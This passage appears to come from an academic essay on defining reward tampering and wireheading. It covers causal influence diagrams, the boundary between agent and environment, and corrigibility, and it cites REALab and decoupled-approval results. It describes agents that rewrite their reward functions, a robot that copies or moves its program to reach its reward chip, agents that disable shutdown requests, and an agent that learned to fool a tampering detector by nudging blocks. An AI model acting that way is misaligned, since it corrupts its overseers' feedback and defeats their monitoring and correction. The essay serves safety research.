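The definitions require the reward parameters, the update rule and the intended conditions. The claims about current-reward-function agents require three further assumptions, which earlier work combined under the name "modification independence". If one of these assumptions fails, the definition still classifies each act the same way, but the agent may have a new reason to tamper.

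| Assumption | Missing arrow | If it fails, the considering agent | If it fails, the ignoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward function is private | From the implemented function to the state | May tamper | May tamper |
| It is uninformative about transitions | From the intended function to the state | May tamper | Still has no reason to |
| Rewards are state-based | From later functions to rewards that the current function assigns | May tamper | May tamper |

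The implemented function must be **private**, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. As an invented example, suppose a robot's current function gives 1 for every clean room, and the robot can clean five rooms alone. A second robot reads the first robot's reward program and will help only if that program also rewards helping others. If the first robot makes this change, the two clean eight rooms, even with the time the first spends helping in return. The first robot's current function gives 8 for making the change and 5 for leaving the program alone, so the robot edits its own reward function. Using the current function to evaluate the future doesn't prevent this, because the edit leads to more clean rooms.

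The reward function must be **uninformative**, meaning that it must not help the agent predict what will happen next. Suppose guests will bring mud into either the kitchen or the hall, with equal probability. The robot gets 1 if it waits in the correct room and 0 otherwise, so guessing has an expected reward of 0.5. Only the owner knows where the guests will be. If the robot damages its reward program, the owner will repair it and give extra weight to the room that the guests will use. A considering robot expects its later self to read the repaired program and go to the correct room, so it values damaging the program at 1. An ignoring robot assumes that it won't look at the repaired program, so it values damaging the program and leaving it alone equally, at 0.5.

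The current reward function must be **state-based**, meaning that it scores states of the world and gives no credit for having a particular reward function later. The paper doesn't give a case where this assumption fails, but here is a hypothetical one. A manufacturer wants its robots to stay up to date, so it adds a bonus for every step in which the reward program has the latest version number. A robot can earn the bonus by writing a false version number into the program. The current function rewards this change, so both kinds of agent have an incentive to make it if the bonus is large enough.

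Real systems may easily break the first two assumptions. Owners read their machines' settings and react to them, and what owners want usually depends on things they know about the world. Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions may not fully hold in many contexts and recommend judging each case separately.

### What a diagram can rule out

The paper supports its claims about agents by looking for paths in causal influence diagrams. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove the theorem behind this method for diagrams with a single decision. According to their definition, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

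E[U_(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

given what the agent knows when it decides. Here U is the agent's total utility. U_(X_d) is the utility it would get if X took the value that it would have had under a decision d, while the agent's actual decision still determined everything else.

We can apply this to the rocks and diamonds by reducing the grid to one decision between the first and third plans. The third is optimal and yields a reward of 3. If the reward parameters instead had the values they would have had under the first plan, −1 for rocks and +1 for diamonds, but all three objects stayed in the goal area, the reward would fall to 1 − 2 = −1. The agent therefore has an incentive to control the parameters.

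Next, suppose the reward program always returns the maximum reward of 3, whatever the parameters are. The agent then has no incentive to change the parameters, because doing so doesn't affect the reward. Both cases fit the same diagram, with one path from the action to the reward through the objects and another through the parameters.

The theorem states that a diagram *admits* an incentive on X exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one model with this diagram has the incentive. If there is no such path, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the utility. Changing X in the way the definition requires then leaves the utility the same, whatever the probabilities and rewards are, so no model with the diagram has the incentive. To prove the other direction, Everitt, Carey and colleagues construct one model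 that has the incentive. Other models with the same diagram may lack it, so a path doesn't show that a particular model has the incentive.

*MONA* (2025) uses this theorem to compare an ordinary agent with one that optimises only its current step, including an overseer's approval of that step. It concludes that the ordinary agent "has" a control incentive over all later states and rewards, though it should say only that the agent may have one. It also concludes that the short-sighted agent has no such incentive, which follows from the missing paths. But the short-sighted agent still has paths to its current state and rewards, so the diagram doesn't rule out tampering that benefits the agent within one step.

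A missing path means that the agent has no incentive to tamper, but it may still tamper as a side effect. In one example from *Agent Incentives*, a system that recommends posts to maximise a user's actual clicks may gain by changing the user's opinions. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the original user. This removes the path through the user's changed opinions, but the posts can still change those opinions. Similarly, a robot that gains nothing by altering its reward program may still knock over the computer that runs it. Such accidents count as function tampering under the definition, but the guarantee about incentives doesn't rule them out.

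Causal diagrams also do a poor job of representing relations that change over time. If a robot could build a cable to its reward computer, the modeller would have to include an arrow for that connection before the cable existed.

### Do the intended conditions assume the answer?

A critic could object that the definition already includes the designer's opinion of the behaviour. The informal version invites this objection because Everitt and colleagues write that the intended conditions typically include the agent not tampering with the source code, and then define tampering as making a condition fail. The formal version avoids this circularity by listing state-action pairs, but someone still has to choose which pairs to list.

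Stuart Armstrong made the general point in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019) that wireheading exists only relative to a desired goal. In his example, an AI gets its reward when a human tester presses a button to show that it is behaving well, and the AI tricks the tester into pressing it. This looks like a clear case of wireheading, but if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector and the designers want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave, the AI is doing exactly what they want, with the same software and the same behaviour. In a comment, Everitt asked whether this dependence on a goal resembles the way that calling something an agent depends on the observer's stance, and Armstrong agreed that it does to some extent.

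The causal definition reproduces both of Armstrong's verdicts. In the first case, the task-relevant feature is how well the AI behaves, and the trick breaks the relation between this behaviour and the button. In the second, the task-relevant feature is the pressed button itself, so the relation is intact. The verdict therefore depends on the designer's purpose, which the designer must state in the model.

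The best reply to the objection is that the conditions can be proved wrong. The prediction is that if they hold, the implemented reward function will eventually match the intended one. On the grid, an agent that visits the user and leaves the tiles alone ends up with the intended parameters of −1 and +1. If the user's tile set both parameters to +1 by mistake, the conditions would still hold but the functions would differ, and the designer would have to admit that the conditions were inadequate. The designer also can't label just any unwelcome behaviour as tampering. A lazy robot that never influences its reward function isn't tampering with it, however many conditions it breaks.

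I find this reply persuasive only in part.

 

More than one list of conditions fits the prediction. A list that allowed the agent to flip both tiles exactly once would also lead to the intended function, and under that list the self-repairing agent in the table would not be tampering. The prediction also refers to Θ_*, so nobody can test it without already knowing what the designer wants.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes agents that exploit a flawed reward from agents that exploit a poorly constrained environment. Fixing the environment often means enforcing constraints that designers had left implicit. The paper calls the boundary between the two cases "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the constraints together specify the task. The objection is fair when designers write down a condition only after an agent has broken it, but if they write it down first, anyone can check the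 agent's behaviour against it.

### Designated channels and other recent uses

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives designers a similar role. It studies agents that should accept changes to their goals if the request arrives through a designated channel, and divides the state into the agent's goal and everything else. Two of its conditions resemble the assumptions behind current-reward-function optimisation. A "basic" goal does not reward the agent for having a particular goal, much like a state-based reward. Another condition, which resembles privacy, requires that two agents with different goals cause the same outcomes if they take the same action.

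Hudson's remedy addresses the considering agent's habit of avoiding the user. In the paper's example, an agent heading for a target has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and it can make a detour to a button that disables such requests. The agent can also refuse a request at no cost. With invented numbers, suppose the options have these values under the original goal:

| Option | Original value | Value after the transformation |
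|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 8 | 8 + δ |

The transformation rewards each route as if the agent had refused shutdown, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting shutdown. The agent then does best by going directly and accepting shutdown. Hudson notes that this doesn't strictly discourage the agent from blocking shutdown requests when it loses no reward by doing so, so the designer has to make sure that blocking them reduces the agent's reward at least a little.

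Hudson also defines an incentive for goal tampering without using a list of conditions. Outcomes are valued by the agent's present goal, and the value of an outcome in which the goal changes is capped at the value of the same outcome with the goal preserved. If the cap changes which actions are optimal, the goal encourages tampering. The robot that edits its reward program to gain a helper has such a goal, because the cap lowers the value of the edit from 8 to 5, so the edit is no longer better than leaving the program alone. This definition uses the agent's own goal, whereas Everitt and colleagues' uses the designer's conditions. Because it classifies goals, it can't be used to decide whether a particular act was tampering.

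Other recent papers use the terms more loosely. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists reward tampering (direct interference with reward mechanisms) separately from wireheading (modifying one's own reward processing). A robot that overwrites its reward program seems to belong in both categories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares the reward mechanism to a human who hands fish to a trained bear. It points out that an AI that could not tamper during training could later reinterpret its past rewards as coming from this mechanism, and behave very differently once it could seize control of the mechanism. In the causal model, the arrow from the action to the reward function would be missing during training and present afterwards.

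Experiments on language models fit the definitions to different degrees. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which models trained on a series of increasingly gameable environments later rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. They did this in less than 1% of cases in new environments, and further training reduced the behavior but did not eliminate it.

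According to the review, such a training sequence may not arise naturally. The definition is easy to apply here, though, because the implemented reward function was a specific object that the models could edit.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapt safety gridworlds into text and compare the observed reward with a hidden one that reflects the intended goal. Models often scored well on the observed reward and badly on the hidden one, and reinforcement learning widened the gap. This gap shows that the observed reward is a poor guide to the task, but calling it tampering would also require identifying the reward function or its input in each gridworld and stating the conditions that the agent broke. Çağatan and Zhao add that some apparently safe behaviour came from models misunderstanding the task, so an agent that leaves its reward function alone may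 not have noticed that it could change it.

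## How the verdict depends on the boundary between agent and environment

Definitions of wireheading rely on a boundary between the agent and its environment. Actions cross this boundary in one direction and percepts in the other, so moving it changes what counts as an action. A real robot doesn't come with such a boundary, and a modeller can often draw it in several reasonable places.

### One robot, three boundaries

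In this invented example, a cleaning robot has a camera, a reward chip, a memory and a decision program. The camera sends each image to the chip and the memory. The chip turns the image into a reward between 0 and 1 and stores it in an output register. The memory copies the register at every step, and the program reads the memory and issues a command.

Most commands go to the wheels and the brush, but "write" goes along a service cable to the chip and fixes the register at 1. Cleaning yields a reward of 0.8 and writing yields 1. If someone cut the cable, writing would waste the step and yield 0.

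A modeller could draw the line in three places:

- **Chip inside.** The agent is the program, the memory and the chip. It receives images and sends commands to the wheels and brush.
- **Chip outside.** The agent is the program and the memory. It receives an image and a reward, which is the number in the chip's register.
- **Program only.** The agent is the program, and its percept is whatever it reads from the memory. The camera, chip and memory are equipment in the environment.

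The robot issues "write" in each case. The table is based on the assumption that the designer's intended conditions forbid writing to the chip, and it applies the policy-set definition only to this house.

| Definition | Chip inside | Chip outside | Program only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy sets | Not wireheading | Wireheading | Not wireheading |
| Delusion function | Not wireheading | Wireheading | Wireheading |
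| Causal definition | Not tampering | Tampering | Tampering |

If the chip is inside the agent, "write" never leaves the agent, so it isn't an action. No arrow runs from the action to the chip, the images arrive unaltered, and no state-action pair describes the writing, so no intended condition can fail. The modeller could add "write" to the list of actions, but this would in effect move the chip outside the agent.

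With the chip outside, all three definitions give the expected answer. The action has a direct arrow to the reward signal, and removing that arrow changes the optimal policy from "write" to "clean". The register shows 1 whatever the floor looks like, and the robot has broken a condition to get this result.

If the agent is only the program, the reward signal is the number in the memory, and "write" affects this number only through the chip. Majha and colleagues' simplest graph has no node for the chip, so the chip is part of the state and the robot is dualistic. Under the delusion-function definition, it is a dualistic agent that deludes itself. If the modeller gives the chip its own node, as in the later graphs, the policy sets also give the verdict "wireheading".

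### Why an embedded agent has no given channels

*Embedded Agency* gives reasons to doubt that there is a correct boundary between agent and environment. One reason is that the environment is larger than the agent, so it may contain copies of the agent.

Suppose two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences in identical rooms. Whenever one issues "write", so does the other. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, whether an agent controls both copies or only its own depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". If the agent is the program itself, it has two service cables and two chips, and its action channel is no longer one particular wire.

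It is also hard to say what would happen if an embedded agent acted differently. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with an agent that can take $5 or $10 and searches for proofs about what each choice yields. It may prove that taking $5 yields $5 and taking $10 yields $0, and so take the $5. The second claim is then true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and a false premise implies anything. Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, guarantees that one version of this agent finds such a proof if it searches for long enough.

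A robot that reasoned like this might leave its chip alone because it had "proved" that writing to it would yield 0, so its good behaviour would not be evidence that the robot couldn't reach the chip.

A robot could undervalue writing even if it were somewhat uncertain about its own actions. It could make the same mistake as an agent in another of the paper's examples, which is confident that it always takes the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. That agent expects the right path to end badly, because it would be malfunctioning if it went that way. A modeller outside the house can calculate what writing would yield, but only after choosing a channel and varying what goes through it.

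### Intentions and measurements

The simplest answer is to draw the boundary according to the designer's intentions. If the designer built the chip to judge the robot's work, the chip belongs outside the agent, wherever it is on the circuit board. Majha and colleagues' intended arrows and the intended conditions in the causal definition both rely on this idea.

The main weakness is that the designer may have had no relevant intention. Someone who forgot about the service cable hasn't placed it on either side of the line. The rats that gave wireheading its name had no designer. One could appeal instead to what reward evolved to do. In a comment on *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, Gordon Seidoh Worley describes heroin addicts as wireheading from an evolutionary perspective. But evolution has no intentions, so this replaces the designer's purpose with a biological function that someone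 else has to identify.

Stuart Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* (2019) instead starts from a narrow channel intended to measure a goal G, which may be implicit. An agent wireheads if it manipulates the channel so that the channel no longer measures G, instead of moving towards G. The robot's chip is a narrow channel because it is tiny compared with the floors of a house, so writing to it is wireheading under all three boundaries.

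Armstrong tests the definition on an AI that is supposed to raise air pressure. It wireheads if it rewrites its reward counter, threatens the people who set its reward, or builds a small pressurised dome around each barometer. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a serious failure, but not wireheading, because the AI would be changing the atmosphere on the same scale as its goal. Armstrong accepts that definitions based on a particular causal diagram are correct, but argues that they don't cover every case. For example, a diagram might have no node for the air around a barometer.

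The weak point is the word "narrow", which has no clear cutoff. If the domes grow and merge, they eventually become one dome around the planet, which Armstrong wouldn't call wireheading. A commenter replied that no reasonably simple goal would produce medium-sized domes, because the optimal policy can jump when the goal changes slightly. This may make intermediate cases rare, but it doesn't settle whether one that occurs is wireheading.

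How narrow a measurement is also depends on the goal and the world. Armstrong thinks the boat circling for points probably isn't wireheading, since hitting targets is much of the game. The same trick in a city-building game would look more like wireheading, because the score should reflect many more activities. For a robot whose only job is to keep its own camera lens clean, the measurement is about as broad as the goal.

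Africa and Ting also describe wireheading as manipulation of the measurement process. In their self-grading experiment, the measurement is a grade that the model outputs along with its answer. A definition that requires the measuring device to be outside the agent would exclude this case, but Armstrong's definition covers it because the grade is a single number that should track the quality of the answer.

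### Experiments and frames of reference

*Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, offers an experimental test that counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right, moves that way with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips in the opposite direction. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, choosing right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that knows this will switch to left. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent by this test, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

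A further test separates what an agent values for its own sake from what it uses as a means. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops adapting to changes in how slippery the ice is, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

One could test the cleaning robot in the same way, by making the chip ignore the camera and then retraining the robot. If the robot no longer adapts to changes in how the brush affects the floor, it valued a clean floor only as a means to a high number in the register. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies decisions and utilities correctly under several assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every such change.

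A robot that has finished training and no longer learns generally isn't an agent by this definition, because it won't adapt if someone rewires its service cable. The robot together with its training process does count as an agent, but none of the three boundaries above included the training process.

The procedure's main weakness is that its result depends on which variables the modeller includes. If a model omits the variable that an agent values but includes its direct causes, the procedure labels those causes as utilities. For a robot that only cleans, a model without the register or the memory could make the camera image look like what the robot values. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the choice of variables.

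*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that their procedure finds an agent in the mouse example when the model has separate variables for how each part responds to its causes, but not when essentially the same model leaves them out. The paper proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness that doesn't need these variables.

The verdict also depends on how detailed the model is. In an actor-critic system, the critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. A detailed model treats them as two agents, where the actor's objective is a high prediction and the critic's is an accurate one. A coarser model treats them as a single agent with an incentive to control the reward. But if the modeller treats only the critic as an agent, the diagram shows no incentive to influence the reward, even though the system as a whole acts to influence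 it. Similarly, placing the agent's boundary inside the cleaning robot's decision program could hide the reason the robot writes to the chip.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, conclude that whether a system is an agent always depends on a frame of reference. A frame consists of four commitments:

- a boundary around the system
- a reference, such as a set of causal variables, for deciding whether the system is the source of its actions
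- a principle for deciding whether it meaningfully pursues a goal
- a choice of which changes in behaviour count as adaptation

They argue that each commitment can vary. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° can be said to have that goal, and ruling the goal out as meaningless requires something besides the thermostat's behaviour. For the boundary between agent and environment, they cite Nan Jiang's example of a learning algorithm that uses a neural network. The agent could be the whole network or only its last few layers. Jiang shows that even the optimal policy can depend on this choice, which is a direct problem for a definition that compares optimal policies.

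On this view, the table's verdicts need not conflict, because each boundary defines a different agent. When the robot writes to the chip, the program acts on something outside itself, but the program, memory and chip together do not. This view is consistent, but it doesn't help an owner who wants to know whether the robot has wireheaded.

The main weakness is that Abel and colleagues have no rule for choosing a frame, and they leave a formal definition of frames to later work. A manufacturer could choose a frame that puts the chip inside the agent and report that its robots never wirehead. Abel and colleagues mention that one possible rule, based on Daniel Dennett's work, is to prefer frames that predict or explain behaviour well. This rule would count against the manufacturer's frame. If the robot stops cleaning after it writes to the chip, a model with the chip outside the agent can explain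 the change by the reward signal. The manufacturer's model records only images and motor commands, so it cannot explain why the robot stopped.

### Feedback stored in movable blocks

An experimenter can also draw the boundary so that the agent can reach the reward mechanism. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) does this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Most simulators deliver the reward through a separate channel that nothing in the simulated world can touch. In REALab, all feedback must instead pass through "registers", which are physical objects in that world.

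The main type of register is a pair of blocks, a base and an offset, and its value is the distance between them along one axis. Suppose the base is at position 0 and the feedback is 1. The simulator places the offset block at 1, and the agent reads a 1. If the agent pushes the offset block to 6, it reads a 6, but only until the simulator next writes to the register. If it instead pushes the base block to −5, every later reading is 5 too high, because the simulator still places the offset block relative to the base's original position.

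The simulator records both the value it writes and the value the agent reads. If the reward had a separate channel, these values would always be equal, and there would be no difference to measure. The simulator also keeps the true score, which the agent can't alter, so an experimenter can tell an agent that failed to learn the task from one whose feedback became corrupted. The experimenter doesn't have to specify in advance which moves count as tampering, as Majha and colleagues did with the blue tile, because the corruption follows from the simulated physics.

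Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, report results for a task where small apples are worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. They count an episode as tampering if the written and read values ever differ by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, reward from registers | 78% | 1.0 |
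| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Standard, secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The standard agent ignored the apples and carried the registers around. The agent with the secure channel gained nothing by moving them, yet it still disturbed them in 6% of episodes. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish "active" tampering from a failure to keep the feedback mechanism working, so they recommend comparing agents with a baseline instead. With the secure-channel agent as the baseline, the difference of 72 percentage points between the two agents is good evidence of an incentive to tamper.

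The approval agents learn from a score for how good an action is overall, and they maximise only the current score. They mostly gathered apples, but tampered when a register was on their route. The decoupled versions receive a score for an action that they sample separately from the one they take.

An example with invented numbers shows why decoupling helps. Suppose cleaning deserves a score of 1 and writing deserves 0, but taking the action "write" adds 5 to whatever score the agent reads in that step. An ordinary approval agent reads 1 for cleaning and 5 for writing, so it learns to write. A decoupled agent that takes each action half the time reads an average of 3.5 when it asks about cleaning and 2.5 when it asks about writing, so it still learns to clean. Uesato and colleagues prove their guarantees for this kind of corruption, which adds the same amount to the score whichever action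 the agent asks about. A chip stuck at 1 doesn't meet this condition, because it gives every action the same score.

The tampering detector was a neural network that had caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent it hadn't seen in training. But when Uesato and colleagues trained a new agent with a penalty based on the detector, it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one slightly at a time. The new agent tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off in 46% of episodes.

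Most of the figures are averages over two training runs. The standard agent's tampering rate varied by 20% across three runs, though this is small compared with the gap between that rate and the baseline. Uesato and colleagues simulated the approval scores with a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well human approval would work.

REALab corresponds to the boundary with the chip outside. The agent can move its reward blocks but cannot reach its own source code or the activations of its neural network, so Kumar and colleagues call the platform partially embedded. The registers are also easier to ignore than a human supervisor would be. When the blocks were too far from the apples, the agents didn't explore enough to learn that they could tamper, so the experimenters had to adjust the distance.

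### When the agent spreads, moves or dissolves

Kumar and colleagues took the idea of registers from Botworld, an earlier platform in which everything is a register. Agents and their surroundings in Botworld consist of the same parts and follow the same rules, so no sharp boundary separates them. In theory, the space-time-embedded agents discussed earlier also have no sharp boundary with their surroundings. An agent in such a world can change its own boundary while it runs. The following cases are hypothetical.

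Suppose the robot copies its program to a washing machine, which then sends "write" over the home network. Under the policy-set definition, the verdict depends on whether the washing machine's commands count as the agent's actions. The causal definition can still give a verdict if the modeller keeps treating the original robot as the agent. Copying the program is then an action that later changes the reward function, and it counts as tampering if the intended conditions forbid it. If the designer forbade only "write", the copying does not count as tampering.

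**The agent moves.** The robot transfers its program and memory to the reward chip and sets the register to 1 from there. If the boundary follows the program and memory, the chip is now inside the agent, and the verdicts of all three definitions in the table change from "yes" to "no" partway through the job, while the floor stays dirty. If the boundary stays where it was, the agent under these definitions is the old, empty processor, which no longer issues any commands. Armstrong's definition still gives "wireheading" because the register has stopped tracking the floor, provided one accepts that the program on the chip is the same agent.

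**The agent dissolves.** Other devices overwrite the program piece by piece until nothing in the house adapts to the effects of its actions. Kenton and colleagues' test would then detect no agent. The policy-set and delusion-function definitions no longer apply, because nothing chooses actions or receives percepts. The causal definition can classify what the robot did before this point, but not what happens afterwards. Comparing the register with the floor can still show that the measurement has failed, but that doesn't establish wireheading, because a leaking pipe could also leave the register stuck at 1.
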